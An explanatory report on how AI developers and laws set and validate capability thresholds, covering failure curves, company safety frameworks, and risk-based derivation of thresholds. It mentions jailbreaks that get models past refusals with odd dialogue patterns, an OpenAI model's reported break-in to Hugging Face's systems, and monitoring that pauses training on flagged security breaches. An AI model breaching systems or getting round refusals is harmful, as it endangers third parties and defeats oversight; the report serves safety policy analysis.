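# Setting and validating capability thresholds for AI systems that can fail suddenly and locally

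## What a capability threshold is and how failure can be sudden or local

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model must be withheld from release or given stronger safeguards. Developers worry most about models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and about models that could act autonomously, including by automating AI research. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began to publish such thresholds in late 2023. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to state the point at which risk becomes intolerable. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), nine of the twelve company policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation non-profit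 METR, contain capability thresholds.

Strong safeguards are expensive, take time, and get in the way of legitimate users. A threshold lets a developer put them off until a model is capable enough to need them. People who disagree about when, or whether, dangerous models will arrive can also agree on a threshold. Those who expect such models soon get a commitment they believe will soon take effect, and those who think they will never arrive give up little beyond the cost of testing.

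### The if-then rule and its four parts

Every capability threshold is part of a conditional rule. If a model's capability reaches level T, the developer does not release it unless safeguards S are in place. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance that a capability leads to harm. Examples are training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and guarding its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from an American think tank, includes delay in the rule, so a developer whose safeguards are not ready postpones deployment or development until they are. One detailed case in the primer shows the rule's four parts: a harm scenario, a level, a test and a consequence.

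A harm scenario describes how a model's ability could lead to serious harm, naming the actor, the steps and the damage. In the Carnegie case, the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model acts as an expert adviser, guiding this person through producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Few people have the necessary expertise, and fewer still would want to use it this way, so a model that gives anyone expert advice could greatly increase the number of possible attackers.

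The level sets how much help is too much. Here it is advice good enough to give the actor a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. People choose the threshold, whereas the danger point is the actual, usually unknown, level of capability at which serious harm becomes likely. The safety margin is the distance between the threshold and the best estimate of the danger point. The danger point depends on the world as well as on the model. The primer gives the example of tight controls on DNA synthesis, which might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice and so raise the danger point without any change to a model.

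The ideal test would give two groups of novices basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, give one group the model as well, and compare how many in each group succeed. The difference is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Nobody can run this experiment with a real weapon. Testers can substitute a harmless organism or a few of the hardest steps, but when the primer was written they mostly asked the model questions about biology and chemistry. These tests are easy enough that a model that fails them is probably a poor adviser, but one that passes may still be far from useful.

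*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use to make a decision. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. A model might pass such a test and still lack the dangerous ability in real use. But no practical test would remain to show this, and Karnofsky argues that developers should then act as if the model may well have the ability.

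Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, using tools, prompting or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable than it is. Since most tests are easier than the harm they stand for, a developer can also act early by setting an alert threshold, a lower level that triggers closer testing before a model reaches the capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places its alert thresholds slightly below the main ones, to catch a model that might otherwise cross the main threshold between two rounds of assessment.

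The consequence in the Carnegie case is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined actor would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

### Three other kinds of limit

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, regardless of what the model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This rule does not limit the aircraft's capabilities, such as its speed or range. Risk depends on a model's capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse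 it, how skilled they are, and the state of society's defences. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that aviation has long records and well-understood ways of failing, while AI has neither.

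A training-compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can forecast and measure this figure early, which makes it a convenient first filter. As a proxy for danger, it misses small models with harmful abilities and catches large ones that have none. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the case of a system that scores poorly on general benchmarks but has dangerous abilities in particular areas because of its training data. A fixed threshold can also become outdated as more models pass it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, assumed that the duties for systemic-risk models would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned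 that hundreds of models may pass 10²⁵ within a few years.

A capability threshold works in the opposite way to a minimum quality standard. If a hospital buys software for reading X-rays only when it finds at least 95 of every 100 known tumours, a higher score makes the software more likely to be bought. A higher score on a test of weapons knowledge makes a model less likely to be released. A careless test that understates ability therefore keeps good X-ray software out of the hospital but clears a dangerous model for release.

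### The slope and the step

A graph can show a model's capability along the bottom and, up the side, the probability that serious harm follows if a developer releases the model without further safeguards. The curve might be a slope, where every gain in capability adds a little probability, or a step, which is nearly flat at first, then very steep over a short stretch, then flat again near the top.

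An invented example shows why the shape matters. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100 and a developer will accept at most a 10 percent chance of harm. On the slope, the probability of harm is zero at capability 40 and rises by one percentage point with each further point, so the limit belongs at 50. A developer who mistakenly sets it at 53 will release models with up to a 13 percent chance of harm, which is somewhat worse than intended. On the step, the probability is 1 percent up to capability 50 and 80 percent from 52 onward. The limit again belongs at about 50, but the same three-point mistake could lead the developer to release a model with an 80 percent chance of harm.

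Developers also learn less from experience on a step than on a slope. On the slope, models at 44, 46 and 48 have probabilities of 4, 6 and 8 percent, and a developer who watches for incidents might notice the rise. On the step, all three have a probability of 1 percent, and their clean record gives almost no hint that the edge is two points above the highest of them.

When a task succeeds only if every step does, a small gain in reliability per step can cause an almost sudden jump in success on the whole task. Anterola and colleagues model one kind of cyberattack this way, so the attack's chance of success is the product of each required phase's chance of success, given that the earlier phases worked. They draw on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Suppose for simplicity that a model has the same chance of success at each step. At 90 percent per step, it completes the attack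 about 3 percent of the time. That rises to 19 percent at 95 percent per step and 72 percent at 99 percent.

Other features of real attacks flatten the curve. An intruder who can get in either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw needs only one of the two to work. The same paper uses a different formula for such alternatives, and under it, being weak at one can matter little. Expected harm in this model is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success, added up over types of attack. If skilled groups need little help and beginners need a lot, the jump for each group will come at a different level of capability, and the total may rise more gradually.

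### Three meanings of sudden and local failure

The phrase "sudden, localised failure" can refer to capability, to inputs and settings, or to time.

A failure is abrupt when a small change in capability or conditions takes its probability from low to high. For example, one version of a model that coaches beginners through a long laboratory procedure might leave nearly everyone stuck at the same difficult stage. The next version might be only slightly better at working out from a photograph what went wrong, yet most beginners could now finish.

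Local failure is failure confined to a small region of inputs, tasks or settings, with good performance elsewhere. A model might refuse ten thousand differently worded requests for weapons advice, then comply when a user wraps the request in an odd pattern of dialogue. Such tricks, known as jailbreaks, could get the models of 2024 to cooperate with nearly any task, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The model's average refusal rate would still look excellent, even though an attacker needs only one pattern that works. A capability threshold is poorly suited to this problem because it measures how much a model can do and doesn't show where the model or its safeguards fail. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a proposal to add a "safe operating limit" based on capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics, but these five categories alone don't identify the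 inputs, tasks or settings where a model fails.

Failure can also be sudden in time, with the damage done before anyone can react. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) counts this among the features that make a risk suitable for threshold rules, since the harm may be instantaneous or irreversible and typically lacks adequate warning signs. An attack that shuts down a power grid within minutes would be one example. With AI-assisted fraud, by contrast, society can learn from the early cases. Karnofsky expects that these might lead banks to spend more on detection, which could greatly reduce the potential for fraud before losses grew too large.

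A failure can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose an upgrade raises the reliability of the model in the 32-step example from 90 to 99 percent per step, and the model can now break into most ordinary networks for most users. That failure is abrupt but not local, because it doesn't depend on odd phrasing or a rare setting, and the developer has no small region to close off. A jailbreak that works unchanged on five versions of a model is local but not abrupt along the capability scale. An attack on a power grid could happen in a single night even if the ability to carry it out had grown steadily for years.

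Sudden and local failures are easy to confuse, partly because a small change in the input can start or stop a local failure. For example, changing one word of the odd dialogue may make the model refuse again. But the two need different remedies. A developer who fears a sudden jump in capability needs to set the threshold well below the danger point. That margin may do little against a local failure, which calls for searching the inputs or restricting where the system runs. If the harm itself would be instantaneous, the safeguards have to be working before release.

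### Two questions for validation

Validating a threshold requires checking both whether a model exceeds it and whether it is set in the right place. Answering one question does not answer the other. For the step described above, if the threshold were wrongly set at 53, a flawless test could score a model at 52 and clear it despite its 80 percent chance of causing harm.

Testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is difficult because testers may fail to elicit its full ability, the model may have memorised the answers, and the test tasks may be easier than the real ones. A result can also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its training. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

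The right place for a threshold depends on attackers, defences and damage, so testing the model alone cannot show whether the threshold is set correctly. The same primer describes an experiment that uses no model. Novices attempt parts of the task while a human expert advises them over chat, and a control group works without the expert. If the advised group did no better, the harm scenario would be in doubt, and a threshold based on it might restrict models for little benefit. If the advised group did far better, the transcripts would show where the advice helped and what a test of the model should measure.

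How hard each of the two questions is depends on the kind of limit. Training compute is fairly simple to measure, but the doubts that the EU chairs raised apply to where the line is set. For a risk threshold, the line is easier to set and the measurement is harder. A regulator can argue publicly for a maximum probability of a given harm, but nobody can yet reliably estimate whether a particular model exceeds it. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than compute is.

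Developers have published much less about where capability thresholds should be than about whether their models have crossed them. In 2024 Karnofsky noted that companies had proposed thresholds without explaining their method, and Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether the thresholds kept risk acceptable. In July 2026, after several revisions of the policies, Anterola and colleagues still described company thresholds as set "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". Outside checks are also limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25 percent for third-party validation of its risk models (the reasoning that links a capability to a harm) because only OpenAI approves them. The European Commission's code goes further, since companies that sign it commit to justifying their criteria for acceptable risk as well as describing them.

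## How developers and laws write their thresholds

Most thresholds in company policies describe in a sentence or two what a model could do, or could help someone do, and few contain a number. Company staff then judge whether a model's test results fit the description. OpenAI's policy is the clearest example, because in September 2026 the company placed its model GPT-6 Astra at the policy's highest level for cybersecurity.

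### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an area only if it can measure the capability and describe a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition makes the policy more likely to cover harm that happens suddenly. OpenAI removed persuasion from the policy in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria.

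Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at High could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while one at Critical could open an unprecedented route to harm. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale. Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" would count, as would automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

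A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold needs security controls during development. For biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself acting harmfully before using it widely in-house. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards when it wrote the policy, so the policy required it to halt further development at Critical until it had.

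The thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework are open to interpretation. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that this phrase could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. It also criticizes the cyber threshold for emphasizing automation, since a model might make human attackers far more effective well before it could replace them.

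The most quantitative threshold is OpenAI's for Critical self-improvement. A model crosses it if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and if progress accelerated abruptly, the company could confirm this only months later. The leading indicator, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", is not quantified.

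Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, such as expert probing or laboratory studies. Its conclusion reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

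The policy states no safety margin, though OpenAI says it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The critique argues that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, which a developer could get by adding a buffer for the gains it expects from better elicitation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, goes a little further. It commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example, which is that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This approach requires evidence that a model is safe, but it makes the size of the margin depend on the quality of the tests. Weak tests might lead OpenAI to apply safeguards far too early, while a perfect test could let it clear a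 model just under the threshold. The rule therefore protects against misjudging a model, but not against setting the threshold too close to the point of danger.

OpenAI (2026) published the companion document in May and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The companion document reuses the framework's High and Critical cyber descriptions almost unchanged as Tiers 2 and 3. But the harm it addresses starts much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, compared with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in the framework. A model might need much less ability to cause the smaller harm. The nearly unchanged descriptions therefore suggest that OpenAI did not derive them from the amount of harm it wanted to prevent.

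### "Many hardened real-world critical systems"

The full Critical description requires that a model with tools "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in such systems. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Before anyone can test for this capability, someone has to decide what nearly every word in the phrase means.

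"Many" could be a count or a share. Suppose a model attacks 400 important systems and breaks into 12. Twelve successful attacks would alarm defenders, but the success rate is 3 percent. Whether the model meets the threshold also depends on how much time and computing power it gets, and the framework specifies neither.

"Hardened" might mean only that the owner has installed every update and switched off unneeded services, or that a security team watches the system day and night. The targets in OpenAI's High threshold are "reasonably hardened", so those in its Critical threshold are presumably better defended, but OpenAI gives no standard for telling the two apart.

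The term "real-world" makes a threshold hard to test, because testers cannot let a model attack a working power station. They can instead use copies, or commercial software installed in a laboratory. A copy usually has no staff to notice an intruder and respond, so success there may overstate what a model could do against a real target. But a copy also leaves out a real organisation's forgotten machines and careless employees, which could make the real attack easier.

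"Critical systems" could mean infrastructure such as hospitals and electricity grids, or software that many people depend on, such as an operating system. OpenAI's description of the associated risk mentions military and industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure, but it also mentions exploits "for all software". A model that is excellent at hacking web browsers but poor at hacking industrial controllers would cross the threshold under the second reading but not the first.

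Read literally, "all severity levels" would exempt a model that finds only the most serious flaws. OpenAI probably means that the model must be able to find even the most serious ones. "Without human intervention" leaves open whether a person may choose the target, set up the tools or restart a failed attempt.

OpenAI paraphrased the threshold when it announced that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the designation means that a suitably equipped Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This paraphrase omits "critical" and "all severity levels", and it weakens "without human intervention" because a person could still guide some of the steps. OpenAI may only have been simplifying the language for a general audience, but a model could meet the paraphrased threshold without meeting the original,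 and outsiders cannot tell which version the committee applied.

Vague wording has some advantages. A threshold that named 50 particular products and a success rate would become outdated as the products changed, and a developer could tune a model to stay just below it. Vague wording also lets a committee use its judgement to act on a worrying result that no one foresaw. But the committee could also explain that result away when a release date is near, and a reader of the policy could not show that the committee had broken any rule.

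### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and let the rest continue. It is debatable whether this satisfied the 2025 policy, which calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it was specifying them, and the policy contains no test of whether the safeguards are good enough.

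Eleven days later, after a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework so that it covers training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, but that understates the April 2025 revision, which removed the "low" and "medium" levels, redefined High and Critical, and made self-improvement its own category. OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations. It dissolved its own team for this work in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

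The August announcement also introduced a trigger defined by comparison with an existing model. OpenAI now requires round-the-clock automated monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model "of Sol capability or higher" with tools. Sol is an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated High for cyber. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A threshold defined by an existing model is easier to apply than a written description, because testers can run both models on the same tasks. However, it doesn't show how close Sol is to being dangerous. A new model could also be weaker than Sol in general but stronger at one dangerous task.

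OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework by late November 2026. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it released Astra on 3 September 2026, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

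By November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The reviews assess whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to, so they rely less on a single line between safe and dangerous models. OpenAI still supports such lines, however. At the end of the month, it proposed shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

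### Anthropic's pause pledge

METR found that company policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made the best-known one. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place, regardless of what other companies were doing.

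Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also acknowledged that thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its tests could show that a model was approaching a threshold but not whether the model had crossed it.

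Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds, though ambiguous, were supposed to set off that alarm. Anthropic's argument is strongest where a rival would release an equally dangerous model soon after, and weaker for risks that arise inside the company during training, because a pause removes those risks whatever competitors do.

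OpenAI's framework has had a related exception since 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk and say publicly that it is making the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. The exception concerns the level of safeguards, whereas Anthropic's change concerns whether to stop at all.

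Anthropic kept capability thresholds in the new version, including two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help that would let people with a basic technical background produce known weapons. CB-2 covers helping more capable groups produce novel weapons, which could do much more damage. Both thresholds depend on the skill of the person helped and the severity of the result, but neither specifies how much a model must raise the chance of success. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI now describes this approach as a safety margin.

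### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the cyber level if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is worded like a risk calculation, but the framework gives no figure for "severe". The company may put a model at this level on general release only after judging the model's safety case adequate. It also sets alert thresholds below these levels, which provide a real margin, but it describes the gap only in words.

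Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the fully automated compromise of a corporate network protected to the best current standard, and the harm scenarios that could lead to them. A model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and Meta then stops development. A model is at the high level if it gives significant help without making the scenario possible, and Meta does not release it. Because of the word "uniquely", even a very capable model might stay below the critical level if a competitor's model or a hired expert could provide the same help. The network example is more specific than OpenAI's "hardened" systems because it names protections, such as full patching and multi-factor login, that a tester can reproduce.

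xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set two numerical conditions for deployment. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it appears to believe.

Anyone with the same questions could check these figures, which isn't true of the prose thresholds. But they measure behaviour and safeguards, so a model could become far more dangerous without coming closer to either threshold. The first is also an average, which makes it a poor guide to local failure. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who tried 20 phrasings of a request would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A model could also meet the limit while answering every request in one narrow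 field, if it refused all the others. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases on MASK would pass, and xAI did not explain why it set the limit at half.

### The December 2025 grading

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the paper that gave OpenAI 25 percent for third-party validation, scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so much of the shortfall was in areas where no company did well.

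Almost none of the companies stated a quantitative risk tolerance, which would have served as a risk threshold. Without one, an outsider cannot check whether a capability threshold is strict enough. Most policies also failed to specify the capability at which the company would stop development. The grades apply only to written policies, so a company's practices could be better or worse than its grade suggests. They also predate the 2026 revisions.

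### What the laws require

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires the most detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define risk tiers for each systemic risk, based at least partly on model capabilities. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be above the model's current level, so that there is always another threshold to monitor. Signatories must also apply a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessments and the effectiveness of safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, they must act, which can mean keeping the model off the market. Each company chooses the size of its margin and may disclose little about it. OpenAI, for example, refers only to "appropriate safety margins" in a document written partly to comply with the Code. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

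California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that describes their approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set the thresholds itself, and a company could comply with a very high one. But developers must follow the framework they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Precise wording therefore carries more legal risk, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to stop at a stated test score than a promise to use "holistic judgment."

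New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if their own policies allowed the release. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this prohibition with duties close to California's, so developers will choose their own thresholds when the law takes effect in January 2027.

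## Deriving a threshold from an acceptable level of risk

A developer can derive a capability threshold by deciding how much harm is tolerable and working back to the level of ability that would cause it. Few companies could do this from their published policies, because almost none of those policies give a numerical tolerance. The arithmetic is short, but estimating the inputs and choosing the tolerance are hard.

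### From tolerated harm to a capability level

The calculation starts with a harm scenario. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers typically begin with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. They should also state what tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable the attackers are, since every later estimate depends on these assumptions.

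The developer then estimates how many attacks people attempt each year, how often they succeed with and without the model, and how much damage a success does. The harm the model adds is:

extra harm per year = (attempts with the model × chance of success with it − attempts without it × chance of success without it) × damage per success

The capability threshold is the level of capability at which this extra harm reaches the tolerance.

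The numbers in this example are invented. Criminals of moderate skill attack small hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They make 500 attempts a year with or without the model. Without it, 1 percent succeed and each success costs $4 million, so the annual loss is $20 million. Testers score models from 0 to 100. A model that scores 40 or less does not help the criminals, and each point above 40 adds 0.2 percentage points to their chance of success. The tolerance is an extra $40 million in losses a year.

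Each point above 40 therefore adds one successful attack a year, or $4 million in losses. Ten points add $40 million, the largest increase the tolerance allows, so the threshold is 50. At that score, 3 percent of attempts succeed and the total loss is $60 million a year.

The damage per success is uncertain because the developer may know what hospitals paid in ransom but not what the cancelled treatment cost. If the figure were $40 million, a one-point increase in score would use up the tolerance, and the threshold would fall to 41. If it were $400,000, a model that scored 100 would add only $24 million in damage, and this scenario would not justify any threshold. Smaller errors also affect the threshold, which would fall from 50 to 42.5 if the model attracted new criminals and attempts doubled to 1,000, with everything else unchanged.

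When the curve is steep, the threshold depends much less on the estimate of damage. Suppose the chance of success stays at 1 percent up to a score of 49 and then climbs to 60 percent at 51. The threshold then lies between 49 and 50 whether a success causes $400,000 or $40 million in damage. But if the climb begins at 46, the threshold is three points too high, so a safety margin has to allow for error in estimating where the climb begins. A developer who fears abrupt failure would therefore learn more from studying where the climb begins than from refining the estimate of damage.

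The tolerance in this example is an annual total, whereas company policies usually concern single disasters. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that harm from cybercrime accumulates over many separate incidents. OpenAI's limit of $1 billion per incident would never apply to attacks costing $4 million each, however many hospitals they hit. GovAI also notes that AI helps defenders and might even reduce cybercrime overall. A calculation that leaves out the benefit to defenders could set the threshold too low.

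A tolerance may also have to cover several scenarios. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If the $40 million in the example had to cover every kind of cyberattack, the hospital scenario could use only part of it, and its threshold would be below 50.

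### Using risk to inform the threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They argue that society cares about harm and that capability is only a proxy for it. Companies that choose thresholds without estimating harm may therefore allow much more risk in one area than in another. Companies may also restrict their models too much if they ask only whether a capability could cause a disaster, and not how likely this is.

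The recommendation also assumes that capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. This is true of the measurement itself, but a score isn't enough to decide whether to release a model until someone has judged how dangerous a model with that score would be. In the hospital example, testers might measure a model's score to within one point while the right threshold could be anywhere from 41 upwards. Deriving the threshold in advance moves this uncertainty from the release decision to the threshold, but does not reduce it.

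Doing the calculation early is still useful. A company that makes its estimate before it knows which model the threshold will hold back has less incentive to conclude that the risk is acceptable, and critics have time to find mistakes. But the estimate becomes outdated as attackers and defences change. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that companies also compare a current risk estimate with the risk threshold at release, in case the capability threshold is out of date or was wrong from the start.

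They want risk estimates to inform both decisions without determining either. A company might find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability has large benefits or because the estimate seems unreliable. This is reasonable while estimates are poor, but a company could also use these reasons to dismiss an estimate it simply disliked.

### What makes a threshold usable

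A threshold derived from a sound estimate could still be impossible to apply. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) lists three properties that a capability threshold needs. It must be reasonably convenient to measure. It must correspond closely to the harm scenario, so that there is reason to think a model that reaches it makes the harm more likely. And it must be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the test results will agree on whether the model has crossed it. Gekker, Segal and colleagues consider the last property crucial, because experts should settle their disagreements while designing the threshold, not after seeing a result.

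In an example from Gekker and colleagues, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official worries that software developers employed at power plants and other infrastructure could use it to attack their own workplaces. These insiders can already program and know the site, so the official learns little from testing the system for those skills. But they can't move between machines on the network without setting off alarms. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest a threshold at which the system can write malicious code that does this and has a high probability of evading standard security products.

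Testers can install standard security products in a laboratory and count how often the products catch the code. Experts would probably disagree much less about the result than about whether a model can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems", as OpenAI's policy puts it. But "high probability" still needs a number, which the scenario alone doesn't provide. An expected-harm calculation could show whether the official should worry when half of the attacks go unnoticed, or only when nearly all of them do.

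Gekker and colleagues also mention setting the threshold relative to a baseline, such as what attackers can already do. This avoids having to estimate damage, but it doesn't distinguish a trivial improvement on existing tools from a disastrous one.

### A risk model for cyberattacks

Using risk to set capability thresholds makes sense only if someone can estimate how harm changes with capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The team modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model follows the calculation above, but splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the yearly attempts per attacker. As in the model by Anterola and colleagues, the chance of success is the product of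 the chances at each required stage.

The researchers first estimated losses without AI, using incident data and case studies mostly from before attackers used AI widely. To estimate how each factor would change as models improved, they used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws found through programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts to estimate each factor, assuming that attackers had unrestricted access to a model able to solve a given task and all the easier ones.

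SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small businesses with ransomware. Even this required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. Each set contained a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. For the other scenarios, SaferAI used a language model playing five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

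A computer simulation then combined the estimates. It repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Thousands of these draws would show how likely each level of annual loss is, given what the experts believe.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated higher losses from attackers with the best AI of late 2025 than from attackers without AI. Losses were lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons. The simulated experts thought that current AI might mislead and hinder attackers, and they tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. Part of the apparent fall may therefore come from the method. No single factor drove the increases across the scenarios, so a calculation based only on the chance of success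 could miss much of the harm.

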